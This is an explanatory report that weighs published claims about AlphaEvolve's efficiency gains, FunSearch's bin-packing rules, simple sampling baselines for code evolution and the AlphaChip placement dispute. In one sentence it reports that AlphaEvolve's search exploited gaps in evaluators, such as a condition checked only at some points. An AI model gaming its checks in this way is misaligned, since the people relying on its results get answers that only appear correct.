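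Nobody has published how much compute the searches used. Novikov and colleagues say only that thousands of samples from a language model are enough. If the search tried 5,000 tile rules and timed each for ten minutes on one chip, it used about 830 chip-hours, not counting the language model's compute. At a saving of 1%, training would have to run for about 83,000 chip-hours to save that much. If the search spent 100 hours on every candidate, which they call feasible, training would have to run for 50 million chip-hours. Timing a kernel takes seconds or minutes, so the smaller figure is probably closer.

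Davis, who was sceptical of the matrix multiplication results, found the infrastructure gains impressive, though he said he had too little information and expertise to evaluate them. He asked DeepMind to publish how much human time and computing its results had taken, and how many attempts it had made with different settings, including unsuccessful ones. The 2026 update doesn't provide these figures.

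### Spanner and smaller programs

The update adds two infrastructure figures, neither of which measures computing time saved. One concerns Spanner, Google's distributed database. Databases of this type write new data to small sorted files and later merge them into larger ones, so they write the same data several times. Write amplification is the amount written to storage divided by the amount the user asked to store. AlphaEvolve reduced it by 20% by changing the rules for merging files. If storing one gigabyte had meant writing ten, it would now mean writing eight.

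Less writing frees storage bandwidth and reduces wear on flash drives, but it doesn't make Spanner 20% cheaper or faster. Merging less often may also force the database to search more files to answer a query, or to keep outdated data for longer. The update doesn't report whether reads became slower, what the workload and previous write amplification were, or how widely Google uses the new rules.

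The other figure is a reduction of nearly 9% in the "storage footprint of software", the space that programs take up. It may come from a Google pilot, described in slides on the LLVM site (2025), in which AlphaEvolve evolved rules for inlining to make programs smaller. Inlining means that the compiler copies a function into the places that call it, which often makes the program faster but larger. A smaller program isn't necessarily faster, and program files are usually a small part of what a data center stores. The update says that AlphaEvolve "provided insights" for the new compiler strategies, so people may have done much of the work.

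### AI-PROPELLER: a small gain over a deployed baseline

In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to change the order of machine code within a program file. A processor has to wait if the next instruction isn't in its cache, and placing code that runs together in nearby locations reduces the waiting. The gain was small, at 0.23%, but its baseline is clearer than most.

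Google's existing tool, Propeller, rearranges the code inside each function and separates the parts that run often from those that rarely do. AI-PROPELLER also interleaves pieces of different functions. In the Clang compiler, one function was about 24 megabytes away from another it often calls. Propeller reduced the distance to 25 kilobytes, and AI-PROPELLER placed the relevant pieces 0.2 kilobytes apart.

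| Program | Gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clang | 1.6% | the best existing method for ordering code within functions |
| Google Search | 0.23% | the same method, as deployed in production |

When the researchers forced each function's code back together in the Clang layout, the gain fell from 1.6% to about 0.3%, so most of the gain comes from interleaving functions. Propeller's developers had tried interleaving before, but producing the layout took three to ten times as long. The new version has no noticeable effect on build time.

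Mamatha Ananda and colleagues report the 0.23% saving for one Search workload and give no measurement for Google's whole fleet. They don't say that Google has adopted the new layout or what share of its computing the workload takes. If it were a tenth of the fleet, the saving would be 0.023% of the total. They say the gains are statistically significant. Repeated runs differed by only 0.02 to 0.04% on the machines they used for the search, but they give no such range for the Search workload.

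AlphaEvolve's share of the credit for the gain is also debatable. The run on Clang took 2.7 days. In each of 12 rounds, AlphaEvolve proposed code and Vizier, a conventional optimizer, ran 100 trials to tune the code's numerical settings. The resulting rule differed from the old one in three constants and in how it sorted the pieces of code. It gave no gain on Search until Vizier found other values for the three constants. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues don't report what an engineer would have achieved using only Vizier.

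They stress that gains of this size are valuable and hard to achieve in programs that already use the best available optimizations. The point about difficulty is convincing, because Propeller alone had already made Clang 7.3% faster, and a further 1.6% is more than one would expect from another pass over the same code.

### Gains that customers report

Companies outside Google report much larger gains. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, and the May 2026 update list more than a dozen users between them, including these:

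| Customer | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, payments | training speed doubled, with better model quality | its own training pipeline |
| Schrödinger, molecular simulation | about 4x faster training and use of its models | not stated |
| Kinaxis, supply-chain software | over 90% less running time | its mature algorithms, on benchmark data |
| FM Logistic, warehouses | 10.4% better routes | its previous, heavily optimized routes |

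According to InfoQ (2026), the evaluator runs on the customer's machines, so customers can measure their gains themselves. But they report these gains in Google's marketing, without running times, and may have measured them with the same evaluator that guided the search.

Klarna's figure covers a whole training pipeline, so Amdahl's law doesn't reduce it further. The search ran for three weeks and tried nearly 6,000 programs. Klarna's engineers credit "deep architectural rewrites", which suggests that the old and new pipelines train different networks. That is fine if quality improved, but it makes the choice of baseline more important. Google Cloud's *Rex Lin*, a profile of the project's leader, adds that training had to be deterministic, giving identical results on every run. This can rule out some fast GPU operations, so the old pipeline may have been slower than an ordinary one. Klarna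 gained 50% and Gemini 1%, most likely because Klarna's code had more room for improvement.

Some descriptions present a component's speedup as a speedup of the whole. According to the update, Schrödinger's machine-learned force fields, which calculate the forces between atoms, became about four times as fast. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius write that the company quadrupled "the speed of molecular discovery". If these calculations took 30% of the time in a discovery project, making them four times as fast would shorten the project by 22.5%. Similarly, InfoQ reports that JetBrains achieved a 15 to 20% improvement in code completion delay, but Google's post describes this as a gain in the performance of the whole programming environment.

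FM Logistic is the only one of these customers with an absolute figure. Its 10.4% saving amounts to over 15,000 kilometers a year, which implies that the routes used to total about 144,000 kilometers. Even at a walking pace of 5 kilometers per hour, the company saves about 3,000 hours a year, less than two full-time employees work. That is useful to the company, but readers who saw only the percentage might imagine a much larger saving.

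WPP, an advertising group, reports better predictions rather than faster programs. The update gives the gain in accuracy as 10%, but this is the best case. WPP's lead data scientist gives a range of 5 to 10%, depending on the use, and WPP Research's *AlphaEvolve Pod* reports "up to 10%".

### What 1% is worth

The search needs to succeed only occasionally to be profitable for Google. On a hypothetical computing bill of $10 billion a year, a 1% saving is $100 million a year, enough to pay a large engineering team, and the savings continue as long as the code stays in use. Buntz (2025) also argues that many small gains could compound into large ones.

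Small savings compound, but slowly. Ten successive cuts of 1% reduce the total by 9.6%, and halving it takes 69 such cuts. Speeding up the same component repeatedly also saves less each time. After its 23% speedup, the matrix kernel takes about 4.4% of Gemini's training time instead of 5.3%, so a second speedup of the same size would save 0.8%. To continue at the same rate, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding gains in new components, most of which are small or already well optimized.

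There is little sign of this in what Google has published. In December 2025 Google Cloud still put the capacity AlphaEvolve recovers at 0.7%. The May 2026 update has new results for databases, program size and customers, but no larger figure for the fleet and no further reduction in Gemini's training time. Google may have made such gains and kept them secret, since its training efficiency is commercially sensitive. On the published evidence, AlphaEvolve has made Gemini's training 1.01x as fast, which is worth a lot of money but is small compared with the yearly gains from human research on training methods.

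## FunSearch and code evolution: how much the human setup contributes

AlphaEvolve's results at Google depended on engineers who chose the problems, wrote the starting programs and built the evaluators. To find out how much the search itself contributes, researchers have to change one of these parts and keep the rest fixed. Outsiders can't run such experiments on AlphaEvolve because its code isn't public. But they have tested the rules that its predecessor FunSearch produced, and experimented with open-source systems of the same kind.

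### A rule for packing bins

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch to improve a rule for online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before anyone knows what comes next. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. Two common simple rules are first fit, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that still has room.

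The DeepMind team wrote most of the bin-packing program. Their skeleton takes each item, calculates a score for every bin and puts the item in the bin with the highest score. Their evaluator runs the program on training lists and counts the bins used. The language model wrote only the function that calculates the score, starting from best fit. The search took about a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that results tend to improve significantly when people supply such a skeleton.

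They measured the excess, the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. The last column converts it into bins saved:

| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch | Fewer bins than best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1, the shortest of four standard sets | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% | 0.5% |
| OR4, the longest of the four | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% | 2.4% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% | 3.2% |
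| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% | 3.6% |

Item sizes in many real scheduling problems roughly follow a Weibull distribution. On the longest lists, FunSearch's rule eliminated over 99% of the excess bins, but this reduced the total number of bins by only 3.6%.

FunSearch's rule for the OR lists works by avoiding gaps that no later item will fill. In these lists, bins hold 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 60 units free and another has 95. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving 10 units that no later item can use. FunSearch's rule puts it in the second, leaving 45. The rule leaves a small gap only if it is at most about 7 units.

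### Other instances and a simpler rule

The same rules did much worse on other data. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five rules written by language models with five older ones on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall and FunSearch's OR rule second. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last, with an average excess of 113%, versus 5.85% for best fit.

What the search found may have contributed little to the OR rule's second place. The rule's thresholds are fixed, and the largest is 21 units. In datasets whose bins hold thousands of units, nearly every gap is larger than that, so the rule gives most bins the same score and picks the first one, as first fit does.

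But this test puts specialized rules at a disadvantage. On new Weibull lists of 5,000 items, Sim and colleagues found an excess of 0.69% for FunSearch's rule and 4.14% for best fit, so the original result holds up. A company whose jobs always follow the same distribution would have no reason to care how the rule performs on others.

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Best fit has no information about item sizes, while FunSearch could adapt its rule to a known distribution. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found no earlier research on packing with these particular distributions. They then wrote a rule that also adapts to the distribution but has only two settings, a and b:

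- Put the item in the fullest bin that would have at most a units left.
- If there is none, use a bin that would have at least b units left.
- If there is none of those either, open a new bin.

With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule did 0.71% better on average than FunSearch's rule on items of 20 to 100 units. With a = 1 and b = 21, a variant did 0.12% better on the Weibull lists. Tuning the settings and running all the experiments took a few minutes on a laptop. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate that one FunSearch experiment costs $800 to $1,400.

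The two-setting rule shows that the problem was easy once somebody had asked the question, and that tuned conventional code can match the evolved rules. It doesn't prove that engineers would have found the rule without FunSearch. Herrmann and Pallez arrived at it by studying FunSearch's rules, and they concede that knowing that a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them. Ullrich and Hack had the same advantage when they found AlphaDev's sorting routines by enumeration.

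FunSearch's developers also claimed that its programs tend to be easy to interpret. This is true of the OR rule, which is a list of "if" statements. But for the Weibull rule, Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find that it avoids gaps of less than about 20 units, because that number appears nowhere in the code.

### Evolution against plain sampling

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested the search procedure directly. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system, with two much simpler methods:

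- Independent sampling gives a language model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- Repeated sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and adds them and their results to the prompt for the next 20. It does this for ten rounds and then starts again from scratch.

Unlike code evolution, neither method favors high-scoring programs when it chooses what to show the model. All three methods had $20 per problem and the same prompts, with little expert knowledge in them. The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper, and each asks for a mathematical object that improves a known bound. These are five of them:

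| Problem | Better | Independent sampling | Repeated sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Spread 11 points in a triangle | higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
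| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

Across the nine problems, repeated sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, and another run could easily change the count. The results support the word "competitive" in their title, but they don't show that plain sampling is better. Sampling is faster, though, because the samples can run in parallel. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

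The comparison also doesn't perfectly isolate the search procedure, because ShinkaEvolve divided its budget among three Gemini models of different sizes, while the simple methods used only the largest. A careless setup is unlikely, though, because Gideoni and colleagues adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favor and a ShinkaEvolve developer helped with the runs.

The results are weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve, because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Repeated sampling matched or beat its published figures on four of the nine problems. In the problem with 11-dimensional spheres, AlphaEvolve placed 593, one more than people already knew how to place, and none of the three $20 methods got past 438. Nobody outside Google can tell whether AlphaEvolve's advantage there came from its budget, hints or a better search. Gideoni and colleagues think their conclusion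 also holds for larger budgets. They cite a 2026 paper on mathematical proofs, by a team that includes several AlphaEvolve developers, in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

None of the nine problems is about making code faster. The closest practical test used ten hard optimization tasks from programming contests, with 50 programs per method. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Such a short run may understate how well evolution works, because it needs time to build on its early programs.

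Reusing earlier programs helps in some cases. Repeated sampling, which builds on earlier programs, did better than independent sampling on four of the nine mathematical problems and worse on two. In ten machine-learning competitions, repeated sampling beat a specialized code-evolution system on six, while independent sampling beat it on only two. Both simple methods needed an extra step here, in which the model read error messages and corrected its code, because first attempts almost never ran. The AlphaEvolve team also found that results got worse without the reuse of earlier programs. It is still unclear whether elaborate ways of choosing those programs work better than picking them at random. Elaborate selection may matter more for GPU kernels, where an expert version already exists and each improvement is worth a few percent, but these experiments don't cover that case.

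### Hints and formulations

Gideoni and colleagues also varied the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known result and suggests larger circles in the middle, smaller ones at the edges and a particular optimization package. ShinkaEvolve found its developers' published packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

Six runs are weak evidence. If four of them were going to succeed whatever the prompt, three of those four would fall in the expert group by chance one time in five. Still, many papers compare a new system that uses an expert prompt with older systems that have no such help, so part of the reported gain may come from the hints in the prompt.

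The expert prompt also made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and repeated sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct mistakes their own system tends to make. In an earlier experiment, independent sampling reached ShinkaEvolve's packing once it had a different aid, a function that calculates the largest possible radii exactly. The benefit of expert knowledge can therefore depend on how well that knowledge suits the method.

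The largest gain came from changing the problem's formulation. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a sum of waves. Each is never negative beyond some distance from zero, and the aim is to make the product of the two distances small. Mathematicians had used functions built from four polynomials to get an upper bound of 0.3523 on the smallest possible product. AlphaEvolve kept that formulation and searched for better coefficients, which lowered the bound to 0.3521.

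Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached a bound of 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 gained by searching within the old one. The better functions were outside the original search space, so no search procedure could have found them there.

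This is only one problem, chosen to make the point, and its old formulation was unusually narrow. The reverse test gave consistent results on three other problems. For example, when Gideoni and colleagues limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

### The precedent in neural architecture search

Researchers had a similar dispute about neural architecture search, in which a program chooses how to connect the parts of a neural network. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, with random search over the same set of possible networks. On a standard language task, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better:

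| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random search as DARTS's developers had run it, 8 networks | 59.4 |
| Random search that stops poor candidates early, over 300 networks | 56.4 |
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 |
| DARTS, published result | 55.7 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |

The searches in the first two rows each used two GPU-days of computing time. DARTS seemed 3.7 points better than random search, but 3.0 of those points came from how inefficiently its developers had run the random search. ENAS's developers compared their method with a single random network. In image classification, random search with early stopping had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS.

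The last row comes from a variant that trains one set of weights for all candidate networks, as DARTS does. It needs caution because a second run with a different random seed reached only 56.5, and that one-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the methods. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on architecture search and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

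Random search isn't always this good. In the search that produced the optimizer Lion, randomly generated programs did clearly worse than evolved ones. The difference probably depends on what share of the candidates are any good. In architecture search, people had restricted the choices to combinations of parts that usually work, and in the experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, the "random" programs came from a language model trained on human code. A program made of random instructions, by contrast, seldom does anything useful, so a search that builds on the rare successes has a large advantage.

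### What each control isolates

A fair test of one part keeps the others the same:

| Part | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | evolution or plain sampling | ShinkaEvolve against repeated sampling |
| Prompt | the hints | expert or minimal circle-packing prompt |
| Search space | the formulation | four or eight polynomials |
| Language model | a cheap or an expensive model | AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation problem |
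| Evaluator | the tests or the number of repetitions | accuracy on competition mathematics |

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The team included the mathematician Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, one of AlphaEvolve's developers. On an autocorrelation problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model reached the same result for roughly a seventh to a fifteenth of the price. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

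Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design sequences of language-model calls that answer questions from a mathematics competition. The evaluator scored each candidate on only 90 answers, so the winners were partly lucky. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The researchers then made the evaluator more reliable by retesting the most promising candidates more often. This helped more than a more complex search would have, and independent sampling found a design about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

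These effects don't add up to a total, because the value of a hint depends on the search that uses it.

### Whether the credit matters

One reply to this is that an improvement found by people and a search program together is useful whoever deserves the credit. Georgiev and colleagues make a good case for the combination. They spent at most a few hours on average preparing each problem, and they expect that a conventional approach would usually take significantly longer. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved several. They acknowledge that experts using traditional methods could probably have made some of the same improvements, but few experts would have had time to work on all 67 problems.

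"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" reports that, in the researchers' experience, AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert in the problem. The researchers also had to design the evaluators carefully, because the search exploited gaps in them, such as a condition tested only at some points.

In one of their experiments, a small hint was enough for AlphaEvolve to find a much better result. The task was to find small Nikodym sets, which are collections of points in a finite plane of q × q points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q·log q. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, which is many more when q is large, but not how to do it. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached the size they had named. That number came from earlier human mathematics.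 Herrmann and Pallez had the same kind of advantage over FunSearch, because they knew that a better answer existed.

Sometimes the credit can't be divided between people and the AI system. FunSearch also worked on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line in a certain kind of grid. Its first program raised a bound on how fast such sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program, noticed a symmetry and restricted the search to symmetric sets, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Most of the gain came from noticing the symmetry, but the researchers found it in FunSearch's program and needed FunSearch again to use it.

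How much of the gain comes from the human setup matters to a company that wants to repeat the success on its own code. If most of it comes from the formulation, the hints and the evaluator, the company should first pay for an engineer who knows the problem, and it is sensible to try a $20 sampling script before a more elaborate search system. The source of the gain doesn't change the value of a result already in use, such as the computing capacity that Google recovers with AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule.

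## Google's chip-placement method and the problem of independent verification

Outsiders could test FunSearch's packing rules on new data because DeepMind had published them. Google's method for laying out chips, called AlphaChip since 2024, is harder to check because its main results come from chip designs that Google keeps secret. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers in under six hours. Researchers still disagree about whether AlphaChip beats simulated annealing, an optimization method from the 1980s.

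### How AlphaChip places macros

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing units. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components (mostly memory), and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. Placing connected macros far apart requires long wires that use more power and may deliver signals too late, but packing everything tightly leaves no room for the wires. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, engineers spend months improving a layout, partly because commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate each version.

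AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that places macros on a grid one at a time, largest first. A simpler program then adds the standard cells in clusters. The network's reward depends on the proxy cost, a quick estimate that combines wire length, congestion (how crowded the wires are) and density. Training uses this estimate because it requires tens of thousands of layouts, and fully evaluating each one would take far too long. The reward comes only after the last macro is placed, which is one reason the network needs so many attempts, as *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out.

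Before it works on a new block, the network practices on others, which is called pre-training. For the *Nature* paper, it trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPU chips, then for up to six hours on each new block. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared the results with human layouts from the previous TPU generation on five blocks that they don't identify:

| Block | Wire length, AI against human | Power, AI against human | Slowest signal, human → AI | Total lateness, human → AI |
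|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3% | −4.0% | 136 → 84 ps late | 47.6 → 23.3 ns |
| 2 | −6.1% | −12.1% | 75 → 59 ps late | 98.1 → 170 ns |
| 3 | +0.3% | −2.8% | 18 → 11 ps late | 0.2 → 2.2 ns |
| 4 | −2.3% | +1.8% | 58 → 52 ps late | 17.9 → 0.7 ns |
| 5 | −3.7% | +1.5% | 107 → 68 ps late | 97.2 → 141 ns |

The slowest signal improved on all five blocks, but the total lateness of all signals got worse on three. Wire length and power each improved on three. The paper's description of its results as "superior or comparable" is fair for most of these figures, but five blocks are a small sample.

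The paper also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps those that improve it. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer as the search goes on. Simulated annealing produced layouts with 14.4% longer wires and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's, even though it used 2,880 CPU-hours per block and AlphaChip used 1,920 (counting a GPU as ten CPUs). AlphaChip's figure excludes pre-training, which took 19,200 CPU-hours by the same count, so AlphaChip used less compute overall only if one round of pre-training served more than 20 blocks.

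### What Google released and what it withheld

Google published the code in January 2022, along with the data for Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros. In 2024 it added a checkpoint, the weights of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The TPU blocks and the full settings of Google's design software remain private.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) call AlphaChip fully open-source and state that anyone can read every line of the reinforcement learning method. Their critics object that two important parts, the proxy cost calculation and the placement of standard cells, are available only as compiled programs, which outsiders can run but not read. Both statements are accurate. But even complete code would not let anyone repeat the comparison with human engineers, which also requires the TPU blocks.

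### The dispute from 2022 to 2024

The first challenge came from researchers at Google, whose 2022 study found that a better version of simulated annealing beat the new method. Google declined to publish the study. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee concluded that the study's experiments did not support its claims.

In February 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego, published an outside test of Google's method. The team had reverse-engineered the two hidden parts and compared the method with annealing, human layouts and a commercial program from Cadence. A few months later, in *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined this test with the internal Google study and concluded that the method lagged behind all three. He also criticized the *Nature* paper for withholding most of the inputs and some steps of the method.

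In September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note saying it was investigating the paper, and started a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues report that the journal decided in their favor in April 2024, and they quote an editor as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* published an addendum and removed the note in September 2024. This is good evidence that the editors found no reason to correct or retract the paper, but it doesn't establish how well a stronger version of annealing would do on the TPU blocks.

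Markov republished his critique in November 2024, and Goldie and colleagues replied the same month. They deny his allegation of questionable research practices and say he offers no evidence for it. They mainly objected that the San Diego test had not run the method as published. It skipped pre-training, used 26 programs to collect training data instead of 512 and 8 GPUs instead of 16, stopped some runs too early, and used older manufacturing technologies than Google does. The missing pre-training was a serious fault, because learning from earlier chips is supposed to be AlphaChip's main advantage. In Google's own test on Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six.

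Both sides have a stake in the answer. Two leaders of the San Diego team, Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, helped develop RePlAce, an academic program that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose that he had co-written the internal study he was reviewing. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence, valued at $4 billion according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026).

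### A retest that answers most of the objections

The San Diego team repeated its test, and a journal accepted the new version after peer review in December 2025. In it, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, respond to Google's objections one by one. (This is not the Cheng of the load-balancing papers.)

| Objection | 2023 test | Retest |
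|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | none | Google's checkpoint, plus the team's own pre-training |
| Too little compute | 26 data collectors, 8 GPUs | 256 data collectors, 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds | 400 rounds, with new attempts if training failed |
| Old technology | 45 and 12 nanometers | 7 nanometers added |

The retest still had only half as many GPUs and data collectors as the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Google researchers as evidence that this slows training without making the layouts worse. Their results on Google's own Ariane file are more convincing. With the checkpoint, they reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google had published, so they were probably running the method correctly. Annealing did better still, reaching 0.750.

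The gap was much larger on BlackParrot, an open-source processor with 220 macros, in a 7-nanometer technology:

| Method | Wire length | Slowest signal | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from Google's checkpoint | 8.88 m | 201 ps late | 58 hours, 8 GPUs and 576 CPU threads |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 m | 120 ps late | 10 hours, 80 CPU threads |
| RePlAce | 6.72 m | 96 ps late | 12 minutes, 1 CPU thread |
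| Cadence's program | 6.10 m | 111 ps late | 39 minutes, 8 CPU threads |
| Human expert | 6.52 m | 89 ps late | under 12 hours of work |

AlphaChip did better on some other designs. On Ariane in the same technology, its wires were 14% shorter than the human expert's. Cheng and colleagues tested three designs in three technologies. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip had less total lateness in five of the nine cases according to their table, but six according to their text. The evidence against AlphaChip is therefore stronger for wire length than for timing. For the two larger designs, human experts did better overall in five of six cases.

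Annealing also used less compute. For BlackParrot in an older technology, AlphaChip used 21,507 CPU-hours and annealing used 896. The team had doubled the number of training rounds to answer Google's objection, but half of AlphaChip's total would still be 12 times what annealing used.

Annealing did badly in the *Nature* paper but well in Cheng and colleagues' study, partly because they used a stronger version with more kinds of moves and better starting layouts. They also paused its 80 parallel searches nine times to compare results and replaced the other layouts with copies of the best eight. Like AdamW in the optimizer studies, the older method improved considerably once someone worked on it.

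The retest also casts doubt on how well the proxy cost predicts final results. On BlackParrot, the human layout had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's (1.186 against 0.908), but shorter wires and better timing in the full evaluation. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, the rank correlation between proxy cost and final wire length was 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For the two timing measures, it was below 0.1. The team included only layouts with a low proxy cost, which tends to weaken a correlation. Goldie and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the 2023 test, and also note that machine learning often relies on imperfect proxies.

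The evidence on pre-training supports both sides. Cheng and colleagues found that, for Ariane, a network without pre-training took about as long to reach a good layout as a pre-trained one. But for a version of Ariane four times as large, with 532 macros, training succeeded only with pre-training. Annealing still found a better layout for the larger version than the pre-trained network did, and took 10 hours instead of 189.

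Google can still object that the retest used the original method. Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, had already switched to a better program for placing standard cells, and Google now recommends that version. Cheng and colleagues left that version out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the claims in *Nature*. Google also pre-trains its network on earlier TPU blocks, so the network may perform better on new TPU blocks than on unfamiliar processors.

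### Use in Google's own chips

Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. With the chip mentioned in the *Nature* paper, that makes four TPU generations. They also list seven layouts in Axion, a Google processor for data centers. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

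Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its paper. That seems unlikely, because a bad layout could harm a project worth billions of dollars. Goldie and colleagues recall that winning the TPU team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the usual measures. The growing number of AlphaChip layouts is good evidence that Google's engineers find the method useful.

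AlphaChip's use in production chips is weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives. Synopsys also reports that more than 100 chips have gone into production with the help of its own AI tool, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. Google hasn't published how many blocks it tried AlphaChip on, or how much faster or more efficient the finished TPUs are as a result. It reports that AlphaChip produced shorter wires than its own engineers did, but shorter wires in some blocks don't translate directly into a faster chip.

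The best evidence that AlphaChip outperforms commercial software is a blind study Google ran in May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google can't name the programs because their licenses forbid public comparisons. This result conflicts with the San Diego test, where Cadence's program nearly always produced the shortest wires, even when the team used a 2019 version on Ariane. The TPU blocks may suit AlphaChip better, or the settings may have differed, but nobody outside Google can find out which.

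It is reasonably settled that AlphaChip produces layouts good enough for commercial chips, and that well-tuned annealing usually matches or beats the published method with much less compute on the public designs tested so far. Other researchers have reproduced the annealing results, but as of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the claims in *Nature*. Google has not released the data needed to determine whether AlphaChip beats good annealing on TPU blocks or how much engineering time it saves.

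### Levels of independent verification

The cases so far involve five kinds of checking, from an answer that anyone can verify to the developer's word alone:

| Kind of check | Example | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer anyone can verify | the 48-product matrix scheme | that the answer is correct | that it saves time |
| Released code that outsiders run | Sakana's GPU kernels | speed and correctness on the outsiders' own machines and inputs | performance on private workloads |
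| A reimplementation | the San Diego test of 2023 | that the method works from its description, if it succeeds | whether the method or the copy is at fault, if it fails |
| An audit with access to private data | an independent review of the TPU results | whether the private results are real | anything, to readers who don't trust the auditor |
| The developer's word | AlphaEvolve's savings across Google's data centers | that the developer stands behind the claim | the size of the gain |

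The dispute over the 2023 test shows why a failed reimplementation rarely ends an argument. The developers can point to any difference from the original, and some of those differences may matter. After Google released a checkpoint, Cheng and colleagues could run Google's own network and test much of what was disputed about pre-training.

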